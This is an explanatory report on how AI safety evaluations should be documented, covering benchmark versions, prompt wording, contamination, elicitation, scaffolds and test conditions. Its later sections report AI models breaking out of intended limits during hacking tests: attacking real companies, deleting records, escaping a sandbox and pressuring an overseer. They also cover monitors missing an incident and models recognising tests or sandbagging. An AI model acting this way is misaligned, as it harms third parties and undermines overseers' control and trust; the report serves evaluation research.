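A report should also say whether it used the original or a corrected version of a benchmark. Anthropic found faults in the tasks and grading of the airline section of τ²-bench, in which a model acts as a customer service agent, and published scores from before and after correcting them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.1% and 70% on the original, but 87.8% and 77.4% on the corrected version. Claude Opus 4.1 went from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to half a point ahead. If a report gave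 only the benchmark's name, readers could draw opposite conclusions about whether Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 was better, depending on which version was used.

Developers can also let readers verify that nobody changed the prompts after seeing the results. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests whether models refuse biological research prompts, gives each prompt an identifier computed from its text, and the researchers froze the list before testing any model. If anyone later changed a word, the prompt would no longer match its identifier.

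### How much wording and answer format matter

Gringras ran 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form on five models, with two set-ups for each, which gave 4,400 results:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that did not flatter) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Factual questions about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
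| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On average, models looked safer on the three safety tests but less capable on general knowledge when they wrote their own answers than when they answered multiple-choice questions. The effect varied widely between models. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57.1% against 42.1%) but 15 points lower in open-ended form (60.0% against 75.0%).

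Scoring may account for part of these gaps, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The question sets were also small, with 70 questions on sycophancy and 10 on facts about AI. However, a developer who switches format normally has to switch scoring too, so readers of its report would see the combined effect.

A prompt's wording can affect results even when its format stays the same. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, each in its original wording and four others: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. On average, the wording made little difference. Only 6 of the 20 comparisons with the original were statistically significant,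 and most of those showed fewer unsafe answers than the original wording did.

But the requests that got unsafe responses varied with the wording. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses to 14.9% of requests in the original wording, and to 27.8% in at least one of the five wordings.

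Zhou and colleagues checked whether models failed more often because of the new wordings or because they had five chances to fail instead of one. They ran the original prompts five times on two of the models, at the setting with the least randomness, and no request changed from safe to unsafe. The wording therefore seems to be responsible, at least for those two models. The size of the effect is less certain for other rewordings and newer models, since three of the four rewordings relied on the same Chinese translation software and all five models are now fairly old. In a separate test with harmless prompts, the change went the other way, with models answering the original but refusing some new wording for 6% to 18% of requests.

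*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers publish at least the exact prompt template, the text generation settings, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants, and the rule for combining the results. The last two are easy to overlook. A report could legitimately give either the average over five wordings or the worst of the five, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro the average would be about 10% and the worst about 28%.

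### Items written by models

Language models now write some or all of the prompts in many safety tests, which costs much less than paying experts. A report on such a test should say which model wrote the prompts, because the choice of model can greatly change the result.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested 14 models on harmful multiple-choice questions. People wrote 300 of the questions in Chinese, and three language models, given identical instructions, wrote another 300 each. GPT-5's highest rate of unsafe answers was 1.7% on the human-written questions, 12.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash's, 49.3% on Qwen3-Max's and 82.7% on its own.

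Authorship alone may not have caused this, because the sets may also differ in wording, directness and ambiguity, according to Chen and colleagues. They treat the model-written questions as a stress test and do not base their main conclusions on them. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote none of these questions but showed the same pattern, so the explanation is not simply that models do badly on their own questions. Whatever the cause, a reader who knew the instructions but not the generator could not interpret the unsafe rate.

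In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a more complete record of the prompts in their benchmark, DiagSafe. They name DeepSeek-V3.2 as the generator, describe the instructions it was given, and distinguish 2,401 basic prompts from 1,088 that embed plain harmful requests from the basic set in more complicated tasks. The 11 tested models gave unsafe answers to between 2% and 33% of the basic prompts, but 8 of them exceeded 40% on the rewritten ones. A single overall rate would depend heavily on the mix of basic and rewritten prompts.

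Li and colleagues also had people check 336 of the prompts, and 324 were suitable. If the rest are similar, about 125 of the benchmark's 3,489 prompts are unsuitable. The paper also names the model that wrote the prompts, so a reader can see that it comes from the same developer as two of the tested models, both versions of DeepSeek-V4. This may have affected their results in either direction.

### Questions the model has already met

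In the sample paragraph, 30 of the 100 laboratory questions were public. Suppose that each answer simply passes or fails and that the model answered 80% of the public questions correctly, which is 24. It answered 60 correctly in total, so its score on the other 70 is:

(60 − 24) / 70 = 36 / 70 ≈ 0.51

The model scored 51% on the new questions, compared with 60% overall. A reader can calculate the 51% only if the developer reports the score on the public questions. If the reader knew only that 30 questions were public, they could narrow the score on the rest only to between 43% and 86%.

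The difference between 80% and 51% is probably too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the model memorised anything, because the public questions may just be easier. That explanation would be much weaker if the microbiologists who provided the human baseline did equally well on both parts.

Here contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is. On a safeguard test, it could well make the model look safer than it is, because a model that has trained on a published list of harmful requests may have learned to refuse those requests but not similar new ones.

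Developers try to remove test items from training data, with mixed success. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. For longer tests, it compared sequences of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and dropped documents in which more than 40% of the sequences overlapped with a test. It also dropped documents with canary strings, which are distinctive character sequences that test designers add to text that nobody should train on.

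Some test material still got into the training data. On one problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the model's working ended in a sum that comes to 60,671, yet the model gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic then found reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data. It published the model's score, about 93% without tools, with a warning that contamination may have inflated it. This warning is more useful than a statement that the developer "decontaminated" its data, because readers then know which score to distrust.

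Anthropic corrected another statement about training data in the same system card, this one about ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a model must work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. Anthropic had reshuffled the public training and test sets and trained on a mixture of both, but the first version of the card stated that it had trained only on the public training set. Anthropic published the correction in a changelog dated 24 November 2025. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores that the ARC Prize Foundation had measured on a semi-private set, on which Anthropic had not trained.

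The error does not undermine the main result, 80.0%, which is from the semi-private set. It does affect the old chart, which showed scores on a public test set that had gone into the training mixture. ARC-AGI-1 tests reasoning, not safety, but a similar mistake about a biology benchmark could affect a decision to release a model. The first version was wrong, but precise statements about exposure like this one are useful because the developer can check and correct them. With a dated changelog, readers can then see which incorrect statements they may have relied on.

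Even a test that no model has trained on can be contaminated if a model with web access looks up the answers while taking it. Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.5 search the web during Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Anthropic flagged correct answers if the model had visited known answer sites, if the transcript contained "last exam", or if another Claude model judged that the answer came from the internet. People then reviewed the flagged answers, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases of contamination wrong.

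*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only one of them. A benchmark's designer cannot certify in advance that a later run will be free of contamination, so whoever publishes the score has to make the disclosure. The classification isn't ready to become a standard form, because when two outsiders applied it to published documents, their median agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

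A total such as "30 public questions" is too coarse for a serious investigation. Under the protocol in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), researchers keep a record for every item, including the document it came from, any near-duplicates, and how often it appeared in training. Outsiders usually can't find that last number for a commercial model, so the developer would have to search its own training data and at least describe how it searched and what it found.

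### Scenarios generated for each run

One way to avoid contamination is to generate new questions for each round of testing. *RefusalBench* (2025), a different project from the biological test with the same name, gives a mathematical argument for this. A fixed test is reliable only if it has enough questions and contamination stays below the error that the testers will accept, and adding questions does not reduce contamination. A test with newly generated questions each round only needs enough of them, provided that they are really new and equally suitable.

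The drawback is that there is no fixed list of items to publish. Bloom, an Anthropic tool, works from a configuration file called a seed, which describes the behaviour under test and includes example transcripts, the choice of models and other settings. Bloom uses the seed to develop scenarios, runs them with the tested model and scores the results. The scenarios differ each time, so Anthropic tells users always to cite Bloom results together with the seed. Petri, another Anthropic tool, gives seed instructions to an "auditor" model, which holds a conversation with the tested model. The instructions may just outline a situation or may specify which tool the auditor should use at each step.

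A seed lets someone else repeat the procedure, but not the exact test. If two models face different scenarios, some of the difference between their scores may come from the scenarios. A developer should run the same seed several times and report how much the score varies. If one model's deception rate is 4% in one run and 9% in the next, a three-point difference between two models is weak evidence that one deceives more than the other.

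The record for such a test needs the full seed, the name and version of the generating model, its instructions and settings, the number of scenarios, and the rule for discarding any. For an auditor that improvises, the name and version are especially important, because a brief seed leaves most of the test to that model. The developer should also keep the transcripts of the run behind the published score, since the company that provides the generator may withdraw it, and then nobody could produce comparable scenarios from the seed. An entry might read:

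> We used Model A, version 3, at its default settings to write 200 scenarios from the seed file in the appendix. We discarded 14 because they did not give the tested model a chance to deceive anyone. We repeated the process five times and kept all the transcripts. Two typical ones follow.

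## What should a report say about how the model was elicited?

The invented model scored 60% on its laboratory questions, just below the level of concern, but a more determined user might raise that to 70% with a better prompt and more tools. Davidson and colleagues (2023), whom McCaslin and colleagues cite, found that single techniques, such as training a model to use tools or asking it to reason step by step, can raise its benchmark score enough to rival that of a significantly larger model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the gains from elicitation to those from training with five to twenty times as much computing power.

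This matters most when a developer uses a score to rule out a danger. A model that passes the threshold with a poor prompt would presumably pass with a good one too, so weak elicitation does little to undermine a finding that the model is dangerous. But a finding that it is not dangerous is a claim about what users could get out of it later, so the developer has to show that a capable user couldn't get much more than 60%.

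In its elicitation guidelines of March 2024, METR gave three reasons for measuring what a model could do after some improvement. Somebody may steal the model, or download it if it is open, and fine-tune it. Once a company releases a model widely, many users will try prompts and tools that the testers never thought of. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes that harder to get away with.

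Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they tune their prompts on the test questions, the score will be higher than the same set-up would get on new questions. If they spend far more than any plausible attacker could, they may exaggerate the danger, a problem OpenAI warns about in tests of safeguards.

### What to record

The table lists nine fields, with entries for the laboratory questions. The exact model version and the state of its safeguards also affect what testers can elicit.

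| Field | What the report should state | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions to the model, and how the testers arrived at them | Full text in the appendix; the best of 14 versions on 20 practice questions |
| Scaffold and tools | The software and its version, its internal prompts, what it keeps in memory, and the tools | A simple loop with web search and a calculator; it keeps all earlier messages |
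| Reasoning effort | The setting for how much the model reasons before it answers | The highest of four settings |
| Token and time budget | The limit for each attempt, and how many attempts reached it | 30,000 tokens or ten minutes; 3 of 500 attempts reached a limit |
| Attempts and selection | The number per question, and the rule for combining them | Five; the score is the mean |
| Fine-tuning | The data, method and purpose, or a statement that there was none | None |
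| Effort | Who worked on elicitation, and for how long | Two engineers and a microbiologist, 150 hours in total |
| Stopping rule | Why the testers stopped trying to improve the score | Three rounds in a row added less than one point on the practice questions |
| Other settings | Scores from the same test under different conditions | 55% without web search; 48% with a plain prompt and no tools |

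A report should describe both the system prompt and the scaffold, because they can interfere with each other. Gringras tested one scaffold with a benchmark's restrictive instructions as the system prompt, and in all 10 cases with GPT-5.2 the instructions suppressed what the scaffold was supposed to do. If a report gave only the scaffold's name, readers would wrongly assume that the model had the scaffold's help.

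A token budget can limit a model's score without anyone noticing. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on a cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such results as lower bounds.

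Fine-tuning deserves its own field because it may reveal abilities that prompts miss. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained language models to show certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked best. But as McCaslin and colleagues note, the words "custom fine-tuning" in a report tell readers very little, because the outcome depends on the data and the method.

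A report should also state what ends a single attempt. In the hacking tests described in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an attempt ended when the model submitted the correct flag (the piece of text that proves success), exceeded its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The model could submit any number of flags. Another evaluator might end an attempt after the first wrong flag, and both would report a success rate per attempt even though their stopping rules differed.

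### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Two reports could therefore correctly give 5% and 40% for the same model on the same task. Where testers can measure success over repeated attempts, OpenAI recommends also reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $40 on average, which almost no attacker would find too expensive.

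The formula fails if the result of one attempt helps predict the result of the next. Suppose that 5% is an average over 100 questions, and that the model always solves five of them and never solves the other 95. Ten attempts at each question would still give 5%. If the model instead has a 10% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, ten attempts give about 33%. A model run with little randomness may also give much the same answer every time. The formula's figure is too low if the model or its user learns from each failure, since later attempts then have a better chance than the first. A developer should therefore run the ten attempts and report the results, instead of calculating 40% from a single run.

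How the testers chose the best attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. A hacker can usually see which of ten attempts worked, but a novice with ten conflicting pieces of laboratory advice may not know which one is right. If the testers used the answer key to pick the best answer, the score overstates what such a novice would get.

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 queries has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but it is almost certain to appear among a million independent ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates such risks from a small test. It measures how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, and finds that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Its forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. To make such a forecast, developers need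 the success rate for each query, which they can't recover from an overall average.

### STREAM's criteria

STREAM covers elicitation technique in one criterion and alternative testing conditions in another. To meet the minimum on technique, a developer must say how it prompted the model and sampled answers in each test, whether it provided tools or a scaffold, and whether it did any fine-tuning and by what method. If the model acted over many steps, the developer should also describe the scaffold, tools and environment, though an open-source scaffold only needs to be named. Full credit requires much more detail, including how the developer designed the prompts, example prompts if possible, the fine-tuning data, the limits on tokens or time, and sampling parameters such as temperature, which controls randomness.

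The criterion doesn't require a report to state the hours spent on elicitation or a stopping rule, although the sample answer lists six researchers working over eight weeks, plus 120 hours from outside red-teamers and 40 from subject experts. In that sample, the developer generates five answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one, then makes up to three further attempts at questions with low scores. Disclosing this is commendable, but selecting the highest-scoring answers would require the developer's grader, which a user doesn't have.

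To meet the minimum requirement on alternative conditions, the developer must report results under major variations that matter for safety, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that it tested none. Changes in sampling alone typically don't count. For full credit, it must give summary statistics in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. McCaslin and colleagues hope that routine reporting of such comparisons will discourage developers from publishing only the most convenient one.

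The way a model is elicited can determine whether its score crosses a threshold of concern. In one sample table, a fictional model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% with the same scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers. If the threshold were 60%, only the third result would exceed it. The last step changes both the budget and the selection rule, so readers can't tell which produced the extra 11 points. A better table would include a result with only one of them changed.

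A developer that made no comparisons can still get full credit by explaining why. That seems too lenient for a test meant to rule something out, because a comparison is one of the few signs of whether the model could have scored higher.

### What a scaffold can do to a safety score

Gringras measured the effect of scaffolds on tests of behaviour. The October 2026 version of the paper covers six models and 2,617 questions from four sets, on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses the right requests. Every model answered every question in four set-ups:

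- directly, without a scaffold;
- with ReAct, a loop in which the model can reason, use simple tools and look at the result;
- with a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews the answer and may prompt one revision;
- with map-reduce, which splits the question into parts, has separate calls to the model work on each, and then combines their answers.

That makes 62,808 results, or 60,112 after exclusions. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and disclosed later departures from the plan. The table gives the share of safe answers without a scaffold, and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

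| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (without sycophancy) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

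On average, ReAct and the critic made almost no difference, and map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). A developer could not predict from these averages how a scaffold would affect its own model, because they combine large effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce cut the share of answers that did not flatter the user from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6, and raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

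Much of the loss seems to come from the scaffold changing the question. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and when map-reduce split a question, the model calls that handled the parts rarely included the answer options. Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. The restored version also changed the instructions slightly, so the options may not account for all of the recovery.

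A report should therefore describe how the scaffold works as well as name it. In a small test with 50 bias questions and DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered the score by 28 points, while a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a common software framework, lowered it by only 4. The LangChain version includes the original question in every call. The scaffold's internal prompts also affect accuracy. In another experiment, three scaffolds made the same four calls but differed in how insistently they told the model to look for bias. The most insistent wording lowered accuracy on bias questions for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points.

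These results come from questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals, and may not apply to dangerous capabilities. The scaffolds were also simple and built for the experiment. A configuration error capped the scaffolded answers at 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048, and Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, to build most of the software. The average loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points when Opus 4.6 is excluded, so the main finding doesn't depend on including that model.

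### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A capability test from September 2026 shows a bigger gap. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the same OpenAI model. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that it can build on earlier work.

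The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, because each is the best of six. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Across all six settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A reader who saw only the Standard results would overestimate how much reasoning effort matters, because it hardly changes the score with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

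OpenAI had complained about the Standard set-up two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

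ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both are legitimate, but many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage made this comparison without noting the difference in harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now describes both harnesses.

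ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but if Astra's games had measured a dangerous ability and the threshold had been 80%, a developer that used only the Standard harness would have ruled the danger out.

### Procedures for testers

METR's 2024 guidelines set out a full procedure for elicitation and for reporting it. Testers divide their tasks into a practice set and a test set, improve the set-up on the practice tasks, and sort the model's failures by how easily they could fix them:

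- A spurious failure has little to do with ability and is easy to fix, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, or a refusal.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept.
- A tradeoff has a fix that helps with one task but may hurt on others, such as an agent that checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

Testers can stop once they have removed all spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. They can also stop if they have addressed the five most important causes of failure and new types keep appearing. They then run the test set, where they may still repair spurious failures but must count real ones.

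In their report, the testers should explain why the model failed on each run that fell short of the best result, and list any warning signs. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test suggests overfitting, and a lower score after the testers excluded or repeated some runs suggests that they gamed the result. They should also state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to find one.

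METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". More guidance followed. UK AISI developed a checklist to standardise elicitation experiments across its own teams. Put in the order in which a team might do the work, the main steps are:

1. Establish a suitable baseline against which to measure improvement.
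2. Decide what type of analysis the experiment needs.
3. Run a pilot study.
4. Prevent test answers from leaking into the material used for improvement, and allow for differences between practice and test tasks.
5. Find and fix egregious failures.
6. Make sure that the model uses external tools appropriately.
7. Work through the prompting techniques that could help, such as step-by-step reasoning.
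8. Record the results in a consistent format, including experiments that did not help.

UK AISI records failed experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them. Listing these failures in a published report would be just as useful, because if sensible attempts to raise the score didn't work, that is some evidence that the score was near the highest the model could reach. The institute acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft and treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as evolving norms. It also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A report could do the same by giving separate scores for a novice's set-up and an expert's.

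The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) followed in July with guidance for outside evaluators. It recommends that evaluators always grade different models the same way, but choose whether to use the same prompts and settings based on the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators who refine their method in rounds should document each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. For the laboratory questions, an entry might read: "Round 3: added web search because the model lacked information about recent products; practice score rose from 54% to 58%."

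This log is probably the most useful addition since 2024, because it shows readers whether the improvements were tailing off. The guidance does not cover tests of agents in depth and refers readers to other documents, including METR's example protocol.

### Can a report show that elicitation was sufficient?

A list of settings can't prove that the testers did enough, because a developer could fill in all nine fields and still have missed the one setting that mattered. There is no complete list of techniques, and somebody may find a better technique the week after release. Hours of work don't prove it either, since a large team could spend two months on an approach that was never going to work.

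McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders can hardly verify full elicitation, so they require details that let others judge whether the effort was adequate. A detailed report also lets other teams try to get a higher score. If a second team changes one thing in the published set-up and gets 70% instead of 60%, it has shown that the first score was too low. If several competent teams try and fail, the score becomes more credible, though still not certain.

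In the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's staff could see how the official harness handled memory, changed two settings and published the result. ARC Prize now reports scores from both types of harness. If ARC Prize had published only the percentage, OpenAI could have said that the score looked low but could not have explained why.

The reply is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because the most informative version of the model, without refusals or filters, is usually available only to the developer and a few outside testers. Most readers can therefore criticise the set-up but not run a better one. Developers can partly make up for this by providing their own evidence. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of recommended practices, says they should publish the details of their elicitation or at least demonstrate that it is good. METR suggests first trying the whole procedure on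 a well-known model, to check that it gives the expected score, or on a "password-locked" model of the kind used in *The Elicitation Game*. If the testers can't recover an ability they know is there, they have little reason to trust their method on a new model.

A developer can also report how the score changed as the budget grew. If the score levelled off at 60% well before the limit, that supports the claim that the model stays below 65%, at least with this set-up. If it was still rising when the testers ran out of time or money, 60% is only a lower bound, and the developer cannot use it to rule out the danger.

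## What should a report say about the tested model and the test conditions?

The testers spent 150 hours on elicitation for the laboratory questions, and their record describes what they got out of one particular model. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the one they test may differ from the one they release, or may have different safeguards. Under two separate STREAM criteria, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to specify the exact version or versions they tested, and the safety mitigations that were active during the test, along with any adaptations to elicitation.

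### Which version

Outside testers may receive a model before the developer has finished it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. They call the snapshot "Opus 4.5 Preview" throughout, so readers are unlikely to mistake its results for those of the released model. In one comparison, availability problems forced them to use the released version. They disclose this in two sentences, explaining that they expect the same result because the two versions behaved very similarly on related measures.

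A few days of training can change how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that didn't mention one. If an outside tester had received a snapshot from those three days, the test results would have applied to a version of the model that Anthropic had already abandoned.

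A developer should give the tested version's identifier and date, list what it changed between that version and release, and state which tests it repeated on the final model. If it repeated none, it should explain why it expects the old results to hold.

### Refusals and other safeguards

Suppose that the invented model refused 20 of the 100 laboratory questions, and that the developer counted refusals as failures. The score over all the questions is:

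60 / 100 = 60%

The score on the questions that the model answered is:

60 / 80 = 75%

The threshold of concern was 65%, so whether the model is above it depends on how the developer counts refusals. The 75% score would be a fair estimate of the model's ability if the 20 refused questions were like the other 80, but the model probably refused the ones that looked most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. If a user got around the refusals, the score could be anywhere from 60% (if the model failed all 20) to 80% (if it got all 20 right). The developer can't rule out the danger, because much of that range is above the threshold. It should rerun the test on a version that doesn't refuse or, failing that, publish the number of refusals and both scores.

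McCaslin and colleagues warn against developers reporting results only from models with safeguards applied. These models look less dangerous than they might turn out to be after release, when people discover jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards).

Tests without safeguards can mislead in the other direction, because they show what the model can do rather than what the public can do with the product. During tests in 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real systems while running without their usual cyber safeguards. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents. Readers need results both with and without safeguards, clearly labelled.

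"Safeguards on" is too vague a label, because testers may switch off a model's classifiers but leave its trained refusals in place. Developers should also check that the safeguards they list were actually running. Anthropic disclosed such a failure in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. These conversations were not safety tests, but a tester who relied on the official list of safeguards would also have wrongly assumed that the classifiers were running.

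### Planned and actual conditions

The same problem affected the test environment in four incidents at Anthropic. All four occurred in hacking exercises that one outside partner had built. The testers gave the model a fictional scenario and a target machine, and asked it to retrieve a secret piece of text. They told it in every prompt that it had no access to the internet. In fact, a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and the models reached systems that belonged to other people:

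- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

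Anyone who described these tests from the plan would have wrongly written "no internet access". In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that by the company's own account, the earliest incident it then knew of had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

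The first review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one incident from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these. A developer that reports finding no problems in its runs should therefore state which runs it checked and how.

On 4 August, UK AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that AISI had deliberately given internet access. According to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and put pressure on the person overseeing it. At OpenAI, models escaped from a sealed sandbox (an isolated computing environment) through a previously unknown flaw.

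A connection check before the test would have exposed Anthropic's misconfiguration. It would not have revealed a problem at UK AISI, where the connection was supposed to be open, and probably not in OpenAI's sandbox, which was sealed when the test began. So testers need to check the configuration before a run, monitor the model during it, and review the network records afterwards.

### A record of the environment

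Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside partners who test unprotected models to follow a set of practices meant to prevent accidents. Most of these practices also produce facts that testers can publish. The table gives a record for an invented hacking test with 40 tasks and 200 runs, and separates what the testers planned from what they confirmed.

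| Field | Planned | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3 to 7 March | 3 to 9 March, because of a power failure |
| Testers | An outside company, paid by the developer | As planned |
| Time and access | Three weeks with an unprotected model and its full reasoning | Two weeks; summaries of the reasoning only |
| Systems | A simulated company network | No name or address in it belongs to a real organisation |
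| Network access | None, except to the model itself | Test connections failed before every run; no outside traffic in the records |
| Isolation | A sandbox | The model failed to get out in 50 supervised attempts |
| Scope | Targets and permitted actions in every prompt | As planned |
| Solvable tasks | All 40 | 38; the testers excluded the other two |
| Monitoring | A program that stops any run that leaves the scope | It stopped 3 runs, which count as failures |

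The scope matters because none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic now wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still holds if the configuration is wrong. A false claim may also confuse the model. Anthropic thinks its models may have doubted whether the systems they saw were real because testers had told them there was no internet access.

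Unsolvable tasks lower the score and increase the risk of an accident. When a target is offline or a task can't be completed, agents often look for another way to succeed, which can take them outside the exercise.

Monitoring affects the result too. If a monitor stops a run, the testers can't see what the model would have done next. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what it can learn from monitored use. The testers should report how many runs the monitor stopped, how they scored those runs, and whether they tried the monitor on known cases. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

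Testers' time and access limit what they can find. Souly and colleagues report in their summary that they saw the full chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. They could therefore search GPT-5's visible output for suspicious remarks, but not its full reasoning.

### Did the model recognise the test?

Even in a perfectly sealed environment, a model may work out that it is in a test. It might then behave better than it would with real users, which would make it look too safe in a behaviour test, or sandbag (deliberately do badly) in a capability test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker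 recalls first seeing this awareness arise spontaneously with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases.

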